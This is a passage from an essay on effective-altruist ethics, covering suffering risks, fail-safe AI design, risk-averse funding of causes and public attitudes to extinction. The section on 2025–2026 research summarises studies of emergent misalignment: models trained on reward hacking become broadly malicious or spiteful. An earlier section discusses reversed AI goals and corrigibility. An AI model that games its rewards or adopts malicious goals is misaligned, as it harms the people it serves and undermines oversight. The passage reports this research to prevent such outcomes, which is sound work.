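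Tomasik also gives a rough calculation, which supposes that by default the reachable universe will contain a millionth as much suffering as it could. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering can remove at most that millionth, but if the sign of the AI's goal were reversed, it would produce the full amount. On these numbers, teaching it does more expected harm than good if the chance of a reversed sign is above one in a million.

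The figure of a millionth is only an illustration. If the default were a thousandth, a chance of error a thousand times higher would be acceptable. Designers can also guard against a reversed sign, for example by having independent teams specify the AI's goals separately.

Near misses may not be the worst outcomes for other reasons too. An AI with slightly wrong values might still avoid creating minds that endure torture, while nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goal would rule out simulating them. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what feeling is and create fewer minds that can suffer than a well-aligned AI would. Tomasik says he has no firm opinion, but he recommends research specifically on avoiding near misses, which seems more useful than trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

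That research would have to treat different errors differently. If an AI's only goal were to create happiness, regardless of suffering, reversing that goal would make it prevent happiness rather than create agony. But the same AI would try to fill the universe with minds, so it would be more likely to create miserable ones by mistake. An AI whose only goal was to prevent suffering would not make that mistake, but reversing its goal would be catastrophic because it would then try to create suffering.

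The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions*, a list it now marks as out of date, gave the highest possible priority to the question of whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. Without an answer, people who care mainly about suffering can't be sure that ordinary alignment research helps.

### Three reasons for choosing the safer failure

Suppose developers can build either an ambitious AI or a fail-safe one with a modest backup goal. The backup goal prevents most miserable futures but also replaces some happy futures with painless extinction.

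| Outcome | Utility | Ambitious design | Fail-safe design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | +100 | 70% | 60% |
| Painless extinction | 0 | 20% | 39% |
| Long miserable future | −100 | 10% | 1% |

The ambitious design has an expected utility of 60 and the fail-safe design 59, so a risk-neutral person who accepts these utilities would choose the ambitious one. There are at least three reasons to choose the fail-safe design instead.

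A person might think that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. She might instead weigh them equally but believe that the worst future would contain more suffering than the best would contain happiness, because it would have more people, last longer or involve more intense feelings. Or she might accept the utilities in the table and be risk-averse.

| Reason | Ambitious design | Fail-safe design |
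|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 59 |
| Suffering counts three times as much as happiness | 40 | 57 |
| The worst future contains three times as much suffering as the best contains happiness | 40 | 57 |
| Risk aversion, with R(x) = x² | 30 | 34 |

We can tell these reasons apart by asking people a question that involves no uncertainty. The question is whether a universe certain to contain both the long happy future and the long miserable one, in regions that never meet, is better than an empty universe. Asking people to rank a happy future, extinction and a miserable future won't help, because everyone will give the same order.

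Someone who gives suffering triple weight prefers an empty universe to one that contains both the happy and the miserable region, because 100 − 300 is −200. Someone who thinks the worst future would contain three times as much suffering does the same calculation and also prefers the empty universe. Someone who is only risk-averse values the two universes equally, because 100 − 100 is 0, and would prefer the one with both regions if the happy region were slightly larger. Her risk aversion makes no difference because nothing is uncertain.

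To separate the other two, we can ask whether a person would still prefer the empty universe if both regions had the same population, lasted equally long and contained equally intense feelings. Someone who would must think suffering matters more than happiness.

She has to answer as an observer outside the universe. If she imagines waking up as one of its inhabitants without knowing which, she faces a gamble between a happy life and a miserable one, and someone who is only risk-averse might also prefer the empty universe.

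Different evidence also bears on each of these reasons. Research on what minds can feel might change a person's estimate of how much suffering the worst future would contain without changing her view that suffering matters more. Better forecasts could make risk aversion irrelevant by showing which future each design would produce.

### How likely is lasting misery?

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction risk in both severity and probability. That seems very far from Pettigrew's one in ten million, but his figure covers only a future in which most people are miserable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks as risks of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", which a mostly happy future could also contain. If 1 per cent of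 the people in Pettigrew's long happy future were miserable, they would live through 10¹⁷ years of misery, 100,000 times as many years as ten billion people live in a century. So nobody can simply put an estimate of s-risk into his model.

Critics reply that deliberate misery on this scale is very unlikely, because many people would use advanced technology to create happiness and hardly anyone would want to fill the universe with pain. A terrible future would also require things to go wrong in quite specific ways. This argument is convincing for sadistic rulers and reversed signs in an AI's goals, though less so for side effects, since an indifferent AI could cause suffering without aiming to. But accidental suffering would probably be less intense than suffering an AI had set out to maximise, so the worst futures seem to be the least likely.

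How much developers should reduce the chance of success to eliminate the risk of lasting misery depends on how risk-averse they are and how much weight they give to suffering. Suppose that risk is one in ten million, the chance of the long happy future is 60 per cent, and eliminating the risk would mean that some happy futures become extinction. With equal and opposite utilities, a risk-neutral person would accept a reduction in the chance of success of at most one in ten million. A risk-averse person with R(x) = x² would accept up to about 1.7 in ten million. A risk-neutral person who gives suffering a thousand times the weight of happiness would accept up to one in 10,000.

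If lasting misery is that unlikely and a good future is fairly likely, risk aversion can't justify an expensive fail-safe measure. Only giving very strong priority to preventing suffering, or believing that the worst futures are vastly larger than the best, could justify one. Risk aversion matters much more if the good future is very improbable, as in Pettigrew's model. Even a risk-neutral person who weighs happiness and suffering equally should want a fail-safe measure that costs nothing and does not reduce the chance of success.

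### Equal happiness and second chances

Most people find the worst pain they can imagine much stronger than the greatest pleasure, but this may only reflect how humans evolved. Natural selection favored limits on pleasure more than limits on pain, because an animal that could give itself endless pleasure would stop looking for food and mates, while one that could give itself endless pain would not want to. Designers of digital minds might be able to remove the limit on pleasure.

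This is a good reply to people who think the worst futures must be more intense than the best, but it does not address the view that preventing agony is more urgent than creating even the most intense happiness. Some people would refuse a week of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness they would get afterwards.

Another reply is that survival gives humanity time to correct its mistakes. If later generations conclude that suffering matters most, they can decide not to spread into space, or to do so carefully. But the generations most likely to make that decision are also the least likely to cause lasting misery. Suppose careful people have an even chance of ending up in control, and the chance of lasting misery is 0.1 per cent if they do and 10 per cent if they don't. Then 99 per cent of the total risk comes from futures in which they are not in control, and relying on their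 caution does not reduce that part of the risk.

Survival still has some value because later generations may notice considerations that nobody has thought of yet. This is also a reason for developers to build corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off. Gloor lists the effect of corrigibility on s-risks as an open question. Corrigibility would give people time to notice a near miss, but it would also let a cruel owner direct the AI for as long as he liked.

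### Why many of these researchers oppose hastening extinction

Many people who give suffering overwhelming priority do not support Pettigrew's Quiet End Foundation. One practical reason is that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out. An AI that killed everyone could spread through space and create minds that might suffer. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that an attempt at extinction that left survivors could also make lasting misery more likely.

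Another reason is that almost everyone else wants humanity to survive. People who tried to end it would make enemies of them and discredit concern about suffering. Fail-safe measures are much easier to agree on. Gloor thinks people with almost any values would find them positive or at worst unobjectionable, and Sotala and Gloor likewise describe preventing s-risks as a goal shared by many value systems.

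Cooperation also protects people who share the same values but make different forecasts. Suppose two donors both think suffering matters ten times as much as happiness. One expects a good future and wants to protect humanity, while the other expects a bad one. If each sabotaged the other's work, both would waste their money, and neither could be sure their forecast was better. Many people are also unsure whether suffering deserves such priority, or believe they have a duty to respect what others want from life. These people have good reason to prefer measures that look worthwhile from several moral views.

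But the fail-safe design in the example lowers the chance of a long happy future by ten percentage points. People who care mainly about that future would object, so Gloor's claim that nobody has much reason to oppose fail-safe measures wouldn't apply. The two sides would have to bargain, as Karnofsky's donors do, or look for a fail-safe design that lowers that chance less.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

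The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* concluded that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider safety community. The Center therefore moved its main research to experiments with language models. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) adapted the fail-safe idea to these models. If AI ends up misaligned, they would rather it were indifferent than malicious, cooperative than uncooperative, and confined to Earth than expanding into space.

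*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* is mainly concerned with personas, the characters a model can adopt. It defines spite as a wish to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake. A spiteful superintelligence might cause suffering on purpose, so a failed attempt at alignment would be less terrible if developers had at least prevented spite.

Experiments suggest how AI models might become malicious by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour often becomes malicious in general. Training on examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits its scoring system instead of doing the task, can have this effect. In one case study, the effect occurred even though the training examples showed no misaligned behaviour. The Center also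 tested whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful elsewhere, but had not published the results when the review appeared.

These findings weaken the claim that a malicious AI would need a malicious designer, but they do not show that a far more capable AI would keep such a persona or use it to cause lasting misery. Warncke and colleagues acknowledge that trying to encourage or suppress particular tendencies might prove misguided.

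The Center also helped develop inoculation prompting as a partial remedy. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove it afterwards. This makes the model less likely to learn the behaviour as a general habit. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk has since published work on a factor that confounds some results with this method, and has decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

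The Center on Long-Term Risk's other main project concerns conflict between AIs. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs, before either can see what the other has done, each bind their successors to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Neither successor can back down, so they may go to war.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni recommends changing how AIs bargain in ways that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two AIs might agree in advance that if their demands clash, each will lose some resources but neither will attack. Both can still demand 60 per cent of what they are bargaining over, and they needn't agree on what would be fair. The agreement makes a clash much less destructive, though it does not prevent one. DiGiovanni warns that AIs or their human overseers could make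 commitments that rule out such agreements.

The Center published this agenda in April 2026 and has since begun testing how willing language models are to make such commitments. It says a staff shortage is holding the work back. It is also developing ways to check whether its own proposals could backfire, because some attempts to promote these agreements might undermine them. The Center on Long-Term Risk said in its 2025 review that it hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026.

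## Dividing money between survival, better futures and present needs

A funder who takes all these dangers seriously still has to divide a limited budget between making extinction less likely, improving the futures in which humanity survives, and helping people and animals alive today. Donors who choose present needs often call that the cautious option, because malaria nets almost certainly save some lives while a grant for AI safety may achieve nothing. Other donors disagree, partly because they take caution to mean guarding against the worst catastrophes first, rather than making sure a donation does some good.

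### Three kinds of caution

Laura Duffy distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. In her opening example, a donor can choose between a 99 per cent chance of saving ten people and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average, 12 rather than 9.9, but many people would choose the first because the second will almost certainly save nobody. This is difference-making risk aversion, a reluctance to back actions that will probably change nothing or might do harm.

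Now suppose the long shot could save only 900 people. It would then save 9 people on average, but someone might still choose it because she most wants to prevent the death of 900 people. She is averse to bad states of the world, whoever causes or prevents them. Buchak's rule, in the form that Pettigrew uses, describes this attitude.

The third kind is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities. Suppose another option has about a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,200 people and about a 1 per cent chance of killing 1,800, but both probabilities are guesses. It saves a net 18 people on average, more than either of the other options, but an ambiguity-averse donor might still refuse it.

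### One grant, judged in different ways

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and a grant can either reduce it by one in a million or save 10,000 people from disease. For now, only the eight billion people alive today count. If humanity died out, the 10,000 would die too, so saving them has a 90 per cent chance of making a lasting difference.

| Attitude | Value of saving 10,000 people | Value of reducing extinction risk |
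|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Averse to bad states of the world, R(x) = x² | 8,100 | 14,400 |
| Averse to making no difference, R(x) = x² | 8,100 | 0.008 |

A risk-neutral funder narrowly prefers to save the 10,000. A funder who is averse to bad states of the world applies the risk function, which squares probabilities, to humanity's chance of survival. The extinction work raises that chance from 0.9 to 0.900001 and its square by 1.8 in a million, so she values the work at 14,400 lives.

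The funder who fears making no difference accepts the same facts as the other funder and uses the same function, R(x) = x², but applies it to the effect of her own grant. She has a one in a million chance of saving eight billion people, and squaring that chance gives one in a trillion.

Counting future people does not necessarily change the funder's mind. With a thousand times as many lives at stake, the extinction work is still worth only eight lives to her. She would switch to preventing extinction if survival guaranteed the 10¹⁹ years of life in Pettigrew's long happy future, but a funder with k above about 2.2 would not.

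A chance of doing harm has a larger effect. Suppose the project has a two in a million chance of preventing extinction and a one in a million chance of causing it. It still reduces the overall risk by one in a million, so the funder who cares about the state of the world values it as before. But the funder who fears making things worse weights causing extinction at about two in a million and preventing it at only four in a trillion. She values the project at about −16,000 lives, and the figure becomes more negative if she counts more future people.

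### Rethink Priorities' comparison of causes

Rethink Priorities applied these attitudes to real and hypothetical projects. To model aversion to bad states of the world, Duffy used Buchak's rule with eight possible states, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether egg-laying hens suffer immensely, whether farmed shrimp do, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

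She modelled difference-making in three ways. The first applies Buchak's rule to the change a donation causes. The second, weighted linear utility, gives extra weight to harmful outcomes in proportion to how bad they are, whatever their rank. In both, work on existential risk counts only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In the third, work counts if it lowers the probability of catastrophe, but because nobody knows how much a project lowers it, the model gives extra weight to the more pessimistic estimates.

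Duffy compared two kinds of existential-risk project. The "risky" one has a larger average effect than the "conservative" one, but is less likely to work and more likely to backfire. She assumed the benefits would last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

The scores below show how much good or harm each $1,000 does, in powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column can be compared.

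| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to bad states of the world | Averse to making no difference | Strongly averse to ambiguity about the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky, long-lasting | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Existential risk, conservative, long-lasting | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Existential risk, risky, shorter-lasting | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Existential risk, conservative, shorter-lasting | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
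| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp (hypothetical) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A donor who is moderately averse to making no difference would rank all four existential-risk projects below doing nothing. She would give up saving ten people for certain only for at least a 5 per cent chance of saving 1,000, whereas a risk-neutral donor would accept 1 per cent. Even a donor who required only 3 per cent would reject all four projects. If the risk function is x^k, the 5 per cent threshold corresponds to a k of about 1.5 and the 3 per cent threshold to about 1.3, so a donor need not be more cautious than Pettigrew's to reject the projects.

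The ambiguity column separates the projects differently. The conservative projects keep their scores because they are likely to reduce the risk at least a little and unlikely to raise it. The risky projects fall below zero, mainly because they could backfire.

Aversion to bad states of the world can also favour causes other than preventing extinction. In this model, it makes cage-free campaigns look better relative to other causes, because Duffy thinks hens are very probably sentient and billions of them are suffering now. The model leaves out futures of vast suffering. If it included one as the worst state, a sufficiently cautious funder might turn against work that made survival more likely, as Pettigrew's donor does.

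Risk aversion can also change the choice within a cause. Lobbying for a road safety law, with about a 24 per cent chance of success, does roughly as much good on average as buying malaria nets. Low to moderate difference-making risk aversion cuts the value of lobbying relative to nets by at least half.

Many of the inputs are guesses. Duffy assumed that hens can feel, on average, about 0.29 times as much as humans, and that there is about a 90 per cent chance they are sentient. If hens can feel only 0.01 to 0.04 times as much as humans, cage-free campaigns would probably still do more good than malaria nets, but less than ten times as much. She also assumed that each project does as much good with its last dollar as with its first, so the results apply only to small donations.

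Rethink Priorities has since built a larger model to guide a fund that spreads donations across causes, and last revised the split on 18 May 2026. The model scores each charity fund over six time periods and under eight attitudes to risk. It then combines several moral outlooks using up to nine methods and allocates an assumed $200 million, $2 million at a time, lowering each fund's score as it receives more money. Under an outlook that includes some probability of AI catastrophe, the model discounts all work outside AI safety by that probability, because a catastrophe might wipe out the benefits.

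One reader worried that half the research team had been strong advocates of animal welfare and none seemed to specialise in global health. The organisation replied that its project lead had started in global health, and that critics could inspect every assumption and point out any they thought wrong. Publishing the assumptions makes bias easier to find, but a reader would need a lot of time to check the hundreds of small judgements involved.

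The fund supports work on nuclear weapons, AI and biosecurity, as well as global health and animal welfare. None of its current recipients focuses on improving the long-term future if humanity survives. But the organisation is reviewing work to protect democracy and may later add the welfare of digital minds.

### Does it matter who makes the difference?

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. A purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it makes the world better, but someone who wants to make a difference may not. In their example, Jon can help after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, he saves six people and 14 still die. If it is mild, he saves two and one dies. If Jon hopes for the severe disaster because he would save more people, he is not being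 benevolent.

Jon can't choose the disaster, so his preference does no harm. But similar preferences can affect what people do under uncertainty. In this version of another of their examples, a coin toss determines how good the world is.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| World if she chooses B | 10 | 21 |
| Difference A makes | 10 | 10 |
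| Difference B makes | 0 | 21 |

A is certain to make a difference of 10. B has an even chance of making a difference of 21 or none, which is worth only 5.25 when R(x) = x², so a difference-making funder chooses A. But with A, the world has an even chance of being worth 10 or 20, while with B it has an even chance of being worth 10 or 21. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore choose B, however risk-averse she is. The difference-making funder would refuse B even if the world it produced on tails were worth 39 instead of 21.

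The problem can be worse when several funders act at once. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does harm equal to losing 0.9 of a life, or a risky project with a one-half chance of saving four lives and otherwise saving none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of the two will work. If each funder weights probabilities by R(x) = x², the one-half chance counts as one quarter, so each values the risky project at 1 and the safe one at 1.1. Both therefore choose the safe project and together do 2.2 lives' worth of good, when choosing the risky projects would have saved four lives for certain.

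Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. Rio and Renzo could understand the situation perfectly and still choose the safe projects, because each wants to be sure of making a difference personally. Benevolent people can also fail to coordinate for other reasons, such as being wrong about what the others will do.

Many independent projects can produce a similar loss even without the perfect arrangement in this example. Suppose 10,000 donors each face Duffy's first choice. If they all play safe, they save about 99,000 people. If they all take the long shot, each gift will probably fail, but together they save 120,000 people on average, with only about a 4 per cent chance of saving fewer than 99,000.

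This argument is harder to apply to extinction. If a thousand funders each reduced the risk by one in a million, together they would still have a 99.9 per cent chance of changing nothing. Pooling makes many separate long shots safer, but these funders are all trying to prevent the same event. So the argument gives them a reason to stop caring about their personal success rate, but it doesn't show that funding malaria nets instead would certainly leave the world worse off.

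Aversion to ambiguity can cause collective defeat too. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn from each urn. Two people each choose an urn to bet on, and one wins if its ball is black while the other wins if it is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives and a win on the unknown urn saves 10.5. If both bet on the unknown urn, exactly one wins, so they save 10.5 lives for certain. If both avoid the ambiguity by betting on the known urn, they save 10.

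Yet each may prefer the known urn. If the chance of winning on the unknown urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, choosing it saves between 4.2 and 6.3 lives on average, compared with 5 for the known urn. Someone who gives the lowest estimate more than 62 per cent of the weight will choose the known urn. Charities that distribute malaria nets have good evidence about their effects, while people who work on AI risk rely heavily on guesswork, so funders who give extra weight to low estimates tend to favour nets. But the chance of extinction is uncertain whatever funders do, and Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to think that trying to reduce it makes the state of the world more ambiguous.

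People might still want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning. Greaves and colleagues accept this as an explanation of the desire but doubt that it justifies it, because someone who finds meaning in benevolence should not find more of it in a preference that conflicts with benevolence. This argument is persuasive for donors who say they want to do the most good, but less so for someone who openly wants to know that she helped a particular person.

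The attitude might also be defensible in a different form. *Better difference-making views* proposes sorting each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and then comparing the two lists, instead of comparing outcomes state by state. In the coin example, A and B then have the same worst outcome, and B's best outcome is one unit better, so the funder chooses B. The revised views might support risky long-term projects even more strongly than risk neutrality does, which would make these views much less appealing to cautious donors.

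A funder could also divide her money. Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that aversion to either risk or ambiguity can give donors good reason to do so. If two charities each have an independent 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing, splitting a gift between them lowers the chance that the whole gift achieves nothing to 25 per cent. A risk-neutral donor who thinks one charity is slightly better would give it everything, unless it ran short of good uses for the money.

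### Are futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

Bostrom has suggested that, as a rule of thumb, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule Maxipok. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, for example under a global dictatorship that never ends.

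*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, argues against this rule. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which the funder wastes her money. The first part measures the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second measures the benefit of improving the future if humanity avoids catastrophe.

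In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but make the future permanently 5 per cent worse, through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If the future is otherwise worth 1, forming the government gains 0.01 and loses 0.05, but following maxipok would still mean forming it.

Risk aversion does little to support Maxipok here. Under Buchak's rule, someone would need a risk-aversion parameter k above 5.1 to prefer the world government, about twice what Buchak considers reasonable. If the risk of extinction were 4 per cent, a risk-neutral person would still narrowly reject the government, but anyone with k above about 1.26 would accept it. Risk aversion can therefore justify giving up some quality for survival when the two are nearly balanced.

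Maxipok would make sense if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless and no action could lead to anything in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy and considers several arguments for it. If the claim were true, improving a future within either group would matter very little compared with replacing a nearly worthless future with an excellent one.

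Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible one. As people grow richer, they may also run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on doing good. But an immortal dictator could understand what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that might change his mind. Wealth makes any goal easier to pursue, including worthless ones, and rich people could spend without limit on status, collections or temples to a favourite god.

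Another argument is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so any future that missed them would be almost worthless by comparison. Bertrand Russell, for example, wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings behave similarly. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves the question open.

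Even if the best uses of resources are that much better, different groups may divide the resources between them. If one group controlled 30 per cent of the galaxy and used it as well as possible, while the others wasted their shares, the future would have about 30 per cent of its possible value. A funder who helped raise that group's share to 31 per cent would do an enormous amount of good without preventing any catastrophe. This seems to be the paper's best argument, because it works even if Bostrom is mostly right.

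Spending on better futures still makes sense only if the improvement lasts. According to the paper, AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, using backup copies to check that their goals had not changed. Groups that settle distant star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could be permanent. If neither happened, later generations could undo today's improvements.

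### Does value keep growing with size?

Another possible defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. If a moderately large, happy civilisation already comes close to that limit, most futures in which humanity flourishes are about equally good, and what matters is reaching one of them.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. Few people would exchange it for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. But if value keeps growing in proportion to the number of happy people, a large enough civilisation would justify the gamble, and there are about 10²² star systems within reach.

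Suppose a funder can choose between one such utopia for certain and a gamble that leads to a much larger civilisation if it succeeds and extinction if it fails. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which she should gamble if she maximises expected value.

| Value of a civilisation n times the size of the utopia | 20 times larger | 10²² times larger |
|---|---|---|
| n (grows in proportion) | 5% | 1 in 10²² |
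| √n (grows ever more slowly, without limit) | 22% | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| n/(n + 1) (levels off) | 52.5% | 50% |

If value levels off as a civilisation grows, doubling a huge civilisation adds little value, while losing it destroys nearly all of it. Because of this diminishing marginal utility, the funder refuses to gamble a huge civilisation for a chance at a larger one, even though she gives every probability its ordinary weight.

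Square-root values are easy to mistake for Buchak's kind of caution, because both can produce the same ranking of gambles. If extinction is worth 0, a gamble with probability p of a civilisation of size n, and otherwise extinction, is worth p√n to a risk-neutral person with square-root values. It is worth p²n to someone who values a civilisation in proportion to its size and has the risk function R(x) = x². The second figure is always the square of the first, so the two people rank all such gambles in the same order. They can disagree only when a gamble has more than one possible surviving future, or when some futures are worse than extinction.

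Both of them give survival priority over size. A person with proportional values and no risk aversion thinks raising the chance of survival by 1 per cent of its current level is as good as making the civilisation 1 per cent larger. For these two, the civilisation would have to be 2 per cent larger to match the same rise in the chance of survival. If value levels off as n/(n + 1), where n is the civilisation's size as a multiple of the utopia's, and n is already 99, the civilisation would have to become about a hundred times larger.

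If the value of happiness levels off, survival looks like the obvious priority only when the badness of misery levels off too. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that it probably doesn't, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If a common-sense utopia has close to the maximum value, while misery can grow with all 10²² star systems, then human survival is bad on average once the chance of the worst future exceeds about one in 10²². This is the same troubling conclusion that Pettigrew reaches, but it follows here without any special weighting of probabilities. As with his argument, a donor could respond by trying to prevent lasting misery directly.

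Bounded value also makes decisions on Earth depend on how much value exists elsewhere. Suppose the universe already contains happy aliens worth a thousand utopias, and value grows with the square root of the total. Our funder should then gamble on the civilisation 20 times larger if its chance exceeds about 5.02 per cent, compared with 22 per cent without the aliens. The threshold falls because any change humans can make is so small compared with the total that the curve is almost straight over that range. It seems absurd that news of distant aliens should make a funder less cautious about human extinction.

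Proportional value has problems too. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) introduced an online discussion in which MacAskill said it seemed problematic to give up a good future for a 10 per cent chance of one 20 times the size. He also thought views on which value diminishes were very problematic, and had no positive view he was excited about.

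### The case for putting survival first

Andreas Mogensen argued in Tremlett's symposium that extinction is permanent, while efforts to improve society's values may fade. A badly governed civilisation may still reform itself after a thousand years. This favours prioritising survival even if futures vary continuously in value. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. If he is right, much of this reason for prioritising survival disappears. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much.

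But preventing one extinction doesn't secure a long future. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 per cent a year, humanity would last another hundred years on average, and saving it once would be worth about 10¹² years of life instead of 10¹⁹. Longtermists usually assume that the risk is temporarily high and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that efforts to prevent extinction mainly make slightly better outcomes more likely, such as the last human dying in 2050 instead of 2049. That seems too pessimistic, because a government that stops an engineered pandemic restores whatever prospects humanity had before the threat. But the value of those prospects may be far from astronomical, and a funder who thinks so has more reason to spend on present needs.

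Preventing extinction can also win support from people of nearly every moral and political outlook, whereas improving the distant future requires a view about which values should prevail. Tyler John, another participant in the symposium, described efforts to improve the distant future, in deliberately cynical terms, as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Work to keep power widely distributed partly avoids this objection because it leaves later generations room to disagree.

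Survival work may need private funders less because its value is widely accepted. MacAskill noted that if a life is valued at $10 million, the American government's figure, avoiding a 0.1 percentage point risk of everyone in the country dying is worth more than $1 trillion. He did not expect anyone to spend that much, but he thought clearer evidence of danger would lead to a lot of spending, while hardly anyone would pay to improve the use of distant galaxies. Other participants answered that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller risks. Governments also often fail to spend what their own figures justify, so a funder can't assume that they will pay for survival work.

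Work to prevent extinction could achieve more when the risk is larger. If the chance of survival is already 90 per cent, eliminating extinction risk would raise the expected value of the future by only 11 per cent. If surviving civilisations would on average achieve a tenth of what they could, improving them might raise that value tenfold. But if the chance of survival is only 10 per cent, eliminating the risk could also raise expected value tenfold, while better institutions would benefit no one in the 90 per cent of cases where civilisation doesn't survive.

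Participants in Tremlett's symposium gave very different estimates of extinction risk. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought misaligned superintelligence had about a 90 per cent chance of wiping out the biosphere this century without a strictly enforced global moratorium. MacAskill put the chance of permanently losing intelligent life from Earth at 1 to 5 per cent. Part of the gap comes from what they count as survival, because MacAskill includes a world of AIs without humans, while Colbourn doubts that such AIs would matter morally. A funder who shares Colbourn's doubt should treat AI takeover as an extinction risk. One who thinks the AIs would matter also has to consider how good their future would be, and could do some good by slightly improving a misaligned AI's values, even if that AI killed all humans.

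## What people say when asked about extinction, misery and happiness

Pettigrew cites studies that found most people are risk-averse, and infers that a donor who respects their attitudes may have to favour hastening extinction. His online critic predicted that ordinary people would call it insane to end the world over a tiny chance of lasting misery. Psychologists have since asked the public about extinction, suffering and AI, but have rarely tested either claim directly.

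### How bad extinction seems

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was.

The main experiments used the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who thinks mainly about the victims should choose the first difference, while someone who thinks about the future should choose the second, because survivors could rebuild. Parfit chose the second but expected most people to choose the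 first.

The researchers gave different people different versions of the question. One version was about zebras instead of humans, and another was about sterility instead of death. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, survivors were certain to have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share who chose the second difference, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

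| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. As Parfit expected, most of the public disagreed with him. A short reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed, and a large majority agreed when promised a very good future.

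The first answers imply that losing 80 per cent of people is closer in value to extinction than to no catastrophe. A risk-neutral person with those values should prefer a coin toss between no catastrophe and extinction to the certain death of 80 per cent. Someone who counted only survivors and followed Buchak's rule would need k above 2.3 to refuse the toss, which is close to the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable. The researchers did not ask about the coin toss, but it is hard to believe that most people would take it. More probably, many respondents had not thought about the future until someone mentioned it.

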